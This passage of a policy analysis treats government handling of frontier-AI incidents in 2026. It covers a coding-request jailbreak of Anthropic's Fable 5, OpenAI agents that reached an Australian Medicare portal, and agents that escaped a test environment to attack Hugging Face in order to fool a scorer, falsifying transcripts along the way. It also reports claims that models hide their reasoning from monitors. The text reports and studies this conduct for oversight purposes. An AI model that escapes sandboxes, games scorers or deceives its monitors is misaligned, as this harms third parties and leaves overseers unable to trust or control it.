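Herrera and Nolan reported that those talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place and no clear next step. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no engineer could honestly promise. People familiar with the talks told the Hindustan Times that some officials also wanted Anthropic to acknowledge that it could have handled the release and its communication with the White House better. Carlini could explain a filter, but he could not apologise or agree to new release rules on Anthropic's behalf.

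Co-founder Tom Brown and head of public policy Sarah Heck took on a larger role as the talks continued. According to Thubron, Wired reported that they were representing Anthropic in the key discussions and that relations had improved since Amodei stopped taking part directly. One person familiar with the calls said Brown "can actually engage".

A source told Axios that nobody had ever replaced Amodei, and that Brown was useful because he could go line by line with government specialists through how the models behave under stress. Much less is public about what Heck did. She could presumably track what Anthropic was offering each agency, which would have been hard from inside a technical meeting.

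Working groups met alongside the senior calls, and technical staff discussed what evidence would reassure the government about jailbreaks. The NSA, Cairncross, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, joined technical discussions. One source thought this was far more agencies than a single technical issue would normally involve.

### The technical disagreement

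Anthropic described the technique as asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fortune (2026) shortened this to "Fix this code". A programmer might make the same request many times a day, but a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and an attacker could use what it finds.

Fable 5's filters sort requests by how likely they are to help an attacker. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, as what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic believes Amazon's technique bypassed the filters only for routine defensive work within this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak would unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak would unlock far more.

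On 12 June, Anthropic said it had seen the technique identify a small number of minor, known flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This was closer to Amazon's concerns, which centred on "proofs of concept", according to people cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security teams use such code to understand a flaw before they repair it, but an attacker can use it as a starting point.

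In Anthropic's retest, weaker models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, also reproduced the exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that Amazon's results would have given an attacker very little new information.

The comparison with less capable models is weaker evidence about the technique itself, because Amazon's examples may not have required Fable 5's full abilities. If the same request also worked on code with much harder flaws, it might have given access to abilities that the less capable models lacked. Anthropic has not reported how often each less capable model succeeded or how the technique performed on harder code.

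A fairer test would use programs with flaws that nobody has published. Suppose evaluators choose 50 such programs. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, finds the flaws in 40 of them, and Opus 4.8 finds them in 15. Opus 4.8 is a natural comparison because it answers when Fable 5's filters block a request. If Fable 5 finds the flaws in F programs when the evaluators use Amazon's technique, the share of the withheld ability that the technique restores is

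(F − 15)/(40 − 15).

The technique has restored 20% of the difference between the two models if F is 20, and 92% if F is 38. In the second case, the safeguards have mostly failed for this kind of work. Amazon's original examples aren't enough to tell which case is true.

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. She has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, so her opinion deserves weight, although Anthropic chose her to review the report.

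Officials had other reasons to worry about the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington. One official complained that Anthropic knew someone could jailbreak the model and released it anyway. Anthropic had publicly acknowledged this possibility at launch, so the disagreement was about how much risk was acceptable.

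### The new filter and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It added that the few answers that got through might not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop others.

The filter also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic has not published the rate, but even a low rate could affect many people because attackers are rare. Suppose users make a million coding requests a day and 100 of them come from attackers using Amazon's technique. A filter that catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else would stop 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked requests, but a defender may have needed the stronger model. Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy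 guardrails" for this reason.

Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". But a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found the company's first changes inadequate and prompted further fixes. Both statements may be accurate, since safeguards can be very strong overall and still fail against a particular technique. CAISI does not appear to have published its own assessment.

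### Scoring the Amazon finding

On 30 June Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, and breadth measures how many offensive tasks it works for. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and discoverability on how easily someone could obtain the technique. Anthropic called Amazon's finding minor but did not publish a score for each criterion. The table gives two plausible readings.

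| Criterion | Case for a low score | Case for a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models reproduced Amazon's results. | The technique might reveal much more on harder code. |
| Breadth | Amazon showed flaw-finding and one exploit demonstration. | The same request might work on many programs, and Anthropic's definition counts different targets. |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker would still have to turn a flaw or a short demonstration into a working attack. | The request takes three words and no special skill. |
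| Discoverability | Specialists found the technique, and Amazon did not publish it. | Any programmer might type the request by chance, and the press had published it by 15 June. |

Officials and Anthropic could agree about the last two rows and still reach opposite conclusions, because the June proposal had no rule for combining the scores. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1. Anthropic gives the finding 0.1 for capability gain and 0.2 for breadth, officials give it 0.7 for both, and both sides give it 0.9 for the other two. If they average the scores, Anthropic gets about 0.53 and the officials get 0.8. If they multiply them, Anthropic gets about 0.016 and the officials get about 0.4, roughly 25 times as high.

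A jailbreak that unlocks nothing new is harmless however easy it is to find, so multiplying the scores makes more sense in that case. But multiplying also makes the result depend heavily on the capability score, which the developer is usually best placed to measure. Officials should therefore run the capability test themselves or choose who runs it.

CNAS proposed a different set of criteria: how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the information it unlocks is, how many people can obtain it, and its "depth", meaning whether it works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's proposal has no separate score for depth, though it could matter a great deal. A model that keeps going for hours, rather than revealing one flaw and then refusing to continue, could do much of the attacker's work.

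### Whether new negotiators resolved the dispute

Relations reportedly improved after Brown and Heck took a larger role, which is the main evidence that changing negotiators resolved the dispute. Several officials had blamed the company's manner. One source told Axios that the solution might be an "attitude fix" if nobody could make the model impossible to jailbreak.

The timing does not fit a simple handover to a new team. Brown had already spoken to Lutnick and Cairncross several times during the weekend that began on 12 June, but the talks still reached an impasse on Tuesday. By Thursday 18 June, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal to restore both models and develop a framework for judging jailbreaks, days before Wired reported that the new team had improved the talks. Officials had also described Amodei's White House meeting in April as productive, so he could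 work with this administration.

The government's stated conditions were mostly substantive. Early in the dispute, an official told the Washington Post that the administration would lift the controls once Anthropic had accounted for everyone with access to Mythos and strengthened Fable 5's protections. When CAISI and the NSA rejected the first changes, Anthropic had to make more. On 26 June Lutnick allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to a limited group, citing in his letter "significant progress" and the company's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. The Pentagon and the NSA still had not approved Fable 5, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

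Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the first group included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In its announcement, Anthropic promised closer cooperation on testing but did not include the acknowledgement about its communication that some officials had wanted.

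The government's negotiators changed too. Lutnick had played little part in the earlier arguments over Mythos, but his department issued the export controls, so he became central to the talks. An official said Lutnick was presenting himself as Anthropic's friend. He and Bessent helped calm the dispute, so an improvement in tone may have been due as much to them as to Brown and Heck.

Both sides also faced outside pressure. In an open letter, the security experts and executives who thought the Mythos models were not unique had also asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. They argued that defenders were losing good tools while freely available Chinese models were only months behind. Senator Mark Warner, who supports mandatory testing, told CyberScoop that such restrictions needed a transparent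 process and consistent standards. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose startup that used Fable 5, sued the government.

The order was also legally vulnerable. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought it was on "very shaky legal ground", because export control law was not designed for publicly accessible AI systems and courts have treated published code as protected speech. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the use of the law as unprecedented. Anthropic, meanwhile, was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be difficult while the government kept its best models off the market.

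Brown and Heck probably made an agreement easier to reach, but the evidence does not show that they caused it. Even if they did, nobody can tell which of their qualities mattered. Brown has technical knowledge and the authority of a co-founder, Heck brought policy experience, and neither had Amodei's history with the Pentagon. A company that only sent a more agreeable spokesperson, without that knowledge, authority or experience, might get a much worse result.

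### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI's experience in the same month also suggests that personalities were only part of the explanation. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners because of the model's capabilities. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June, the day Anthropic received permission to restore Mythos 5 to selected users.

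OpenAI had good relations with the White House and no comparable dispute, but its release of GPT-5.6 was also delayed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, sat beside Trump at the G7 summit on 17 June, while Amodei sat across the table. GPT-5.6 was still on hold on 3 July, two days after Fable 5 returned, when Axios reported that OpenAI was having daily technical discussions about its release.

They may still have helped. OpenAI faced a request before a general release, while Anthropic faced an order with possible criminal penalties after its model was in use. Limiting a new product is also easier than withdrawing one that customers depend on, so the two companies' willingness to comply is hard to compare. OpenAI complied but objected publicly, saying this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

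### What each side should have had ready

The company and the government should each have a named technical contact who can respond at any hour. On 12 June the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, so the company had to infer that Amazon's report was the basis for the order. A government specialist could have confirmed this in a few minutes and sent the exact prompts and outputs. An engineer at Anthropic could then have started reproducing the finding while the executives talked.

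Other companies also need to know where to report a jailbreak. In June, Amazon and at least five others contacted senior officials, some of whom would have been poorly placed to judge what they heard. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process to receive reports, reproduce the jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. Anthropic has promised to monitor its own jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock, which would help if the first warning went to the company.

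Each side also needs someone who can make decisions. The deputy who takes emergency calls for the company should have written authority to restrict a model for a day or two. A short pause would have cost Anthropic money and annoyed its customers, but much less than losing the model for more than two weeks. The deputy should also be able to take smaller steps, such as blocking one technique or limiting access to verified customers.

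The government's decision-maker should be able to name the agencies that have to agree and to accept a temporary fix on their behalf. In June, agency heads approved Anthropic's changes one after another, so satisfying the Commerce Department was not enough. A company can't tell what evidence to prepare until it knows who has to approve a fix.

Developers and regulators should agree on a standard of evidence before they know which company will need it. The standard should specify who reproduces a jailbreak, which weaker models they test for comparison, and what result would justify a patch, restricted access or a full withdrawal. It should also limit how many harmless requests a new filter may block. Otherwise, a company could satisfy the government by making the model much less useful to defenders.

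Officials may have to act before anyone can finish these tests, for example if intelligence shows that attackers are already using a jailbreak. They should then explain the threat to at least one cleared engineer at the company, who can start working on a fix while the model is offline.

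## Reporting incidents and answering for what was said

When a model breaks into someone else's computers, its developer has to decide who tells the victim and the government, how soon, and how sure the company should be before it speaks. A legislature, regulator or court may later want to hold someone to what the company first said. OpenAI faced these decisions twice in the summer of 2026, when its agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

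### The Medicare disclosure

On 18 June, during a test of an unreleased model, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI said the agent had been searching for answers and had not accessed any personal health records. The company discovered the access in August while reviewing past training incidents. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. That was 84 days after the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September.

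On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from a parliamentary committee in Sydney after Sam Altman declined to appear. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had wanted to "understand more of the facts" before contacting anyone (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

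When an engineer finds an intrusion, the policy team should be responsible for telling the government, with engineers supplying the facts. The engineer will naturally want to confirm the intrusion before writing to the other side's security team, but a minister has to decide whether to check other agencies' systems and what to tell the public, often before anyone knows the cause.

OpenAI had contacts in Canberra. Emails from May 2025, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released under freedom of information law, show an advisory firm arranging for Kwon to meet senior officials. The Australian Department of Finance's *Ministerial Meeting Brief* lists him and OpenAI's regional head of policy for a September 2025 meeting with the finance minister. OpenAI had requested the meeting to discuss AI projects and investment.

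Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. This counts in the company's favour, since it could have kept quiet. It also means the government depended on OpenAI's decision to report it.

Anthropic gave evidence by video link through Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, and Jeffrey Bleich, its international special envoy. Orr said Anthropic had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. He was well placed to explain how the search worked, which matters because a review finds only the kinds of breach it is designed to detect. He also said Anthropic would report any such breach within days, a promise that has not yet been tested in Australia.

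None of the three press accounts mentions a private session or an OpenAI engineer appearing with Kwon. They also leave several questions open:

- How did the agent get past the portal's access controls? Kwon said only that the breach was "not super-sophisticated".
- Why did OpenAI's monitoring miss it for at least six weeks?
- Who at OpenAI knew before 10 September, and who decided to wait?

Someone from the team that found the breach could probably have answered the first two. The last is a question for an executive.

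Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, even if it didn't fully understand what had happened. The week before, it had alerted the New South Wales state government to another breach within 48 hours. The company was also reviewing its tests back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Australian government set up a taskforce and began considering whether the Medicare breach had broken the law. It also considered requiring companies to report such incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome.

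Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and a company may send so many that agencies stop reading them carefully. The company can reduce both problems by keeping the notice separate from the explanation. In the notice, it needs to say which system the agent reached, when, what it has done to stop the agent and what it doesn't yet know. Engineers can take longer to explain the cause, as long as the company gives officials a date for the next update.

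### Hugging Face and the outside investigators

In July OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents ran on an internal prototype and on GPT-5.6 Sol, from the model family that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit in June. They escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

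| Event | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | 18 June | 11–13 July |
| First public disclosure | Late September, by the prime minister | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| OpenAI finds out | August | 20 July |
| OpenAI discloses its role | 10 September, by email to the government | 21 July, in public |
| OpenAI gives a fuller account | 6 October, in Kwon's evidence | 26 August, in a technical report |

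OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack much more quickly, but the victim had already made it public and was investigating, so staying silent would have been far riskier than in the Medicare case.

OpenAI's 37-page report conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It left out the prompt researchers had given the agents, and it contained no code, unlike the report Hugging Face had published in July. But OpenAI also let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigate on site for six days over three visits. Their 91-page account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared the same day as OpenAI's.

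A spokesperson could have reported that about 1,200 agents shared an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators could also examine why the agents attacked, because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the test answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many press reports had said the agents were trying to steal the answers. A company that believed those reports might have hidden its answers better without addressing the agents' attempts to fool the scorer.

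They also found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI would have relied on the same kind of record for its own account. An outsider has less reason than a spokesperson to keep quiet about faults in the evidence. METR also disclosed that it had missed a small share of the agents' activity and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

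OpenAI still controlled much of what METR could examine and publish. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and excluded earlier incidents in training, its own investigation and its planned fixes. It could redact any non-public information, and it limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its judgments in drafting the report, but it stood by its main conclusions.

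The investigators therefore could not say what OpenAI had known before the attack or whether its managers had acted properly. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

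METR also wants fuller investigations, which would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such work could take months, so officials would still need a shorter account first.

One investigator gave a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The joint report was limited to narrower findings. Officials who want an investigator's overall judgment may have to ask for it separately.

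### Legal duties to report

California did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. Kodama and Chen list four kinds of critical safety incident under that law:

- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
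- harm from a catastrophic risk
- unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

The last of these comes closest to what happened, since the agents falsified transcripts. SB 53 exempts deception in a test designed to bring it out, but ExploitGym was designed to test hacking. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the statute defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Officials could reasonably conclude that the attack did not meet this requirement. But Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings on the falsified transcripts, so the state may have reached its view without the best evidence.

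*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law before it passed. After the attack, OpenAI asked for a stronger version that would have developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A reporting duty with the same scope would probably have covered both Hugging Face and Medicare.

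The deadlines vary considerably:

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California, SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
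| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

In California, the developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. A company with poor monitoring can therefore overlook a breach for months and still report on time. If the 15-day limit had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have missed the deadline only if it had discovered the breach before 26 August.

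A Californian report can be very short. It must include the date and nature of the incident and whether the incident involved the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The state can share the report with legislators, the governor and federal agencies, but the public cannot obtain it through a records request. CalMatters (2025) reported that even legislators may receive a version without details that the company calls trade secrets. From 2027 the emergency office will publish an annual report on incidents.

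*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, concludes that California needs to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents. Two contributors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Dean Ball, have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, both of which the study discusses, so the call for fuller reports did not come only from the industry's critics.

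The EU asks for more. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets the deadlines above. Companies that have signed the Code must send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. They must also keep the documents for at least five years, which is useful if a regulator later doubts the first account.

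But the EU rules may also miss incidents during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI could have argued that this excluded the internal prototype in the Hugging Face attack and the unreleased model in the Medicare breach. Regulators that want reports of such cases should base the reporting duty on what an agent did to someone else's system, whether or not the company has released the model.

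### Who answers for a misleading statement

SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety framework, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. The statute exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Its prohibitions aren't limited to published documents, so they could presumably cover a private briefing.

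An engineer could commit a violation by telling officials that nobody has got past a filter against biological weapons when the team has a record of two people who did. If the engineer instead predicts that the filter will hold for a year, and has decent test results to support this, the exception would probably apply even if the filter failed the next week.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, but members of the public cannot sue over violations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The company pays these penalties, not the employee who spoke. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance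 and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

Under Section 1001 of the US criminal code, an individual who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter before a federal agency commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The speaker does not have to be under oath, so the law can cover an ordinary meeting with the Commerce Department. It covers statements to Congress in fewer situations, such as committee investigations. An honest mistake is not a crime under this section, and an engineer can reduce the risk further by saying which claims they checked personally.

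In Europe, the AI Act holds the company responsible for its answers. Article 91 requires an authorised representative or lawyer to answer a formal request for information, so the company cannot dismiss the answer as one employee's opinion. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond.

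The power to fine a company for misleading information appears alongside the rule on formal requests, so it probably does not cover a careless remark in the informal dialogue that may come first. If an engineer says something important in that dialogue, officials should ask for it again in a formal request.

Kwon's evidence in Sydney has limited legal weight, despite its publicity. Either house of the Australian parliament can punish a witness who knowingly misleads a committee. But parliamentary privilege prevents Australian courts from relying on the truth of what a witness told a committee, so a prosecutor could not use Kwon's apology to prove that OpenAI broke the law. Investigators would need the company's logs and emails.

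California's lawsuit of 16 November tries to hold OpenAI to what it told the public. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping while it assured people that its tests were under strict control, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) had already announced a subpoena in August, and a coalition of 15 states had demanded transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

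OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. No court has ruled on the claims.

The claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. At one violation for each of the 80 incidents Bonta cites, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would pay only $400,000 between them. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, so the total could be much higher.

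The figure of 80 came from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office how often it had lost control of agents during tests. A lawyer at another company might conclude that it is better to tell the government less. Prosecutors could make that conclusion less likely by seeking lower penalties when a company reports an incident promptly and fully.

### What lobbying records reveal

It is hard to hold anyone to a statement if nobody recorded who made it. US lobbying disclosures are of limited help, especially with technical staff. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time for the employer over three months on lobbying activities, including preparation for those contacts.

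Someone who works 40 hours a week works 520 hours in a 13-week quarter, so the 20% threshold is 104 hours. Suppose a researcher briefs Senate staff on a bill twice and spends 15 hours on each briefing, including preparation and travel. That is 30 hours, or about 6% of the quarter, so the company does not have to list the researcher. Its head of policy spends 260 hours, half the quarter, on similar work and is listed by name. Someone reading the disclosure might think officials had heard only from the policy head, even though most of what they learned about the model came from the researcher.

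The Act does not count public testimony to a committee, or a written answer to an official's request for specific information, as a lobbying contact. In the executive branch, it mostly covers contacts with senior and political officials and White House staff, so an engineer could talk every day to a career scientist at CAISI without making a lobbying contact. The narrow definition is reasonable because a heavier disclosure duty might discourage researchers from helping evaluators. But it also leaves much of the contact that matters most for oversight out of the public record.

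The quarterly reports name the company's lobbyists, the issues they worked on and the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. They do not list individual meetings or the officials who attended.

The European Commission takes nearly the opposite approach. It publishes records of meetings between interest groups and its commissioners, their close advisers and, since January 2025, all staff in management posts. Each entry gives the date, organisation and subject, and managers must also publish minutes. The public can therefore learn that a company met a director at the AI Office, and roughly why. But the entries normally name the organisation but not the people it sent, so readers may not be able to tell whether a researcher attended. The records leave out meetings with specialists below management level.

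Freedom of information requests can fill some of the gaps. The Australian emails and ministerial brief, for example, named the people and the purpose. But such records usually arrive long after the meeting, and only if someone thinks to ask for them. Officials can do better by keeping a short note of each technical briefing that lists everyone present, their jobs and who made each important claim. If they send the company a copy within a few days, it can correct mistakes while people still remember what they said.

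### Employees who speak outside the company's channel

A company has more reason to report an incident if it expects someone else to reveal it. Suppose an incident costs the company a penalty P once the government knows about it. If the company hides it, there is a chance q that the government finds out anyway and adds a penalty L for the concealment. Considering only these penalties, the company does better by reporting when P < q(P + L), or

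L > P(1 − q)/q.

The extra penalty has to be more than nine times the original one if q is 10%, but only larger than the original if q is 50%. The Medicare breach suggests that q can be very low when the victim notices nothing. Employees raise q when they can safely report what they know, so whistleblower protection can reduce the need for very large fines.

SB 53 requires large developers to let staff who assess or manage risk report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must give anyone who files a report monthly updates on its investigation. Employees who suffer retaliation for a protected report can sue. The law does not mention reports to journalists, so a researcher who goes to the press about a legal but dangerous practice cannot count on its protection.

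European law protects whistleblowers more in one respect, because the EU's Whistleblowing Directive can cover someone who goes public if the authorities have failed to act on a report, or if there is good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public. The directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but only for employees whose contracts fall under EU law. The AI Office also has an online tool for whistleblowers, which a worried engineer could use without involving the company's policy team.

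In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some said the models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

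An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Axios published, neither spokesperson disputed that staff held these fears.

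The article is good evidence that serious disagreement existed inside both companies, but much weaker evidence of how many employees shared the fears or whether they were right. Two dozen people are a small share of the companies' staff, some of the sources worked elsewhere, and worried people are more likely to call a reporter. Axios also reported that some insiders thought the problems were fixable. Readers cannot tell which sources had tested the models and which had only heard about them from colleagues.

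The claims became stronger when other outlets repeated them. Farrell (2026), in *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*, summarised the Axios article as a dispute over models that endanger humanity. Axios had described fears about whether the companies could release the models safely and control them, and had said that the models did not yet surpass human intellect in virtually every field. An official who read only Farrell's summary might think the employees had reached a firmer conclusion than they had.

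Legislators who want to question such employees have to give them a safe way to speak. A closed session can keep an employee's name out of the press, but the employer may still guess who attended. Since SB 53 may not cover testimony to a state committee, California's legislators could advise a worried employee to report to the attorney general and get legal advice before testifying. A committee can also ask the company to let named researchers answer questions without a policy colleague present, although these researchers may be reluctant to criticise their employer.

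California already has another way to check anonymous claims about unreleased models. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. Officials could compare the latest summaries from Anthropic and OpenAI with what the employees told Axios. If a summary did not mention that a model hides its reasoning from monitors, they could ask the company whether its risk staff knew about this and who decided to leave it out.

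## Keeping technical contact from weakening oversight

Officials who test models, settle disputes and follow up on incidents spend a lot of time with company specialists. They need the specialists' knowledge, but they may also come to see each problem as the company does, which at worst results in regulatory capture.

### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study of US policy by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. Under this definition, a bad rule that companies did not influence is not capture, nor is a good rule that they lobbied for or that an agency adopted because their advice was right.

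The study draws on 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. At the time, none of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Nine interviews covered information management, in which a company withholds some facts and promotes others, and seven covered deference to people with technical or social status. Most interviewees did not believe that US AI policy had been captured, although many worried about the industry's influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors.

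These numbers reflect experts' concerns in early 2024, before most of the joint testing and disputes of 2026. They do not measure how often companies use each mechanism or how well it works, and the list may have prompted some answers.

Some of the mechanisms can work through technical staff. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else. An engineer can draw officials into technical details without meaning to. If officials spend an hour on whether a filter stops 97% or 99% of one kind of attack, they may never discuss whether the model should be on sale. Technical staff can also give a company influence through their status. Another interviewee described companies promoting "the builders" as the people who really understand AI and therefore aren't afraid of it. But someone who knows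 how a model works may know very little about how a hospital would cope with an attack.

Policy leaders are more involved than technical staff in advocacy and in making broad arguments, such as the claim that regulation would help China win a race. Trade associations can make one group's preference look like the view of the whole industry. Information management can involve both kinds of staff. If the policy team or the lawyers decide which results may leave the company, an honest researcher who presents only those results can still mislead officials.

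### What later studies found

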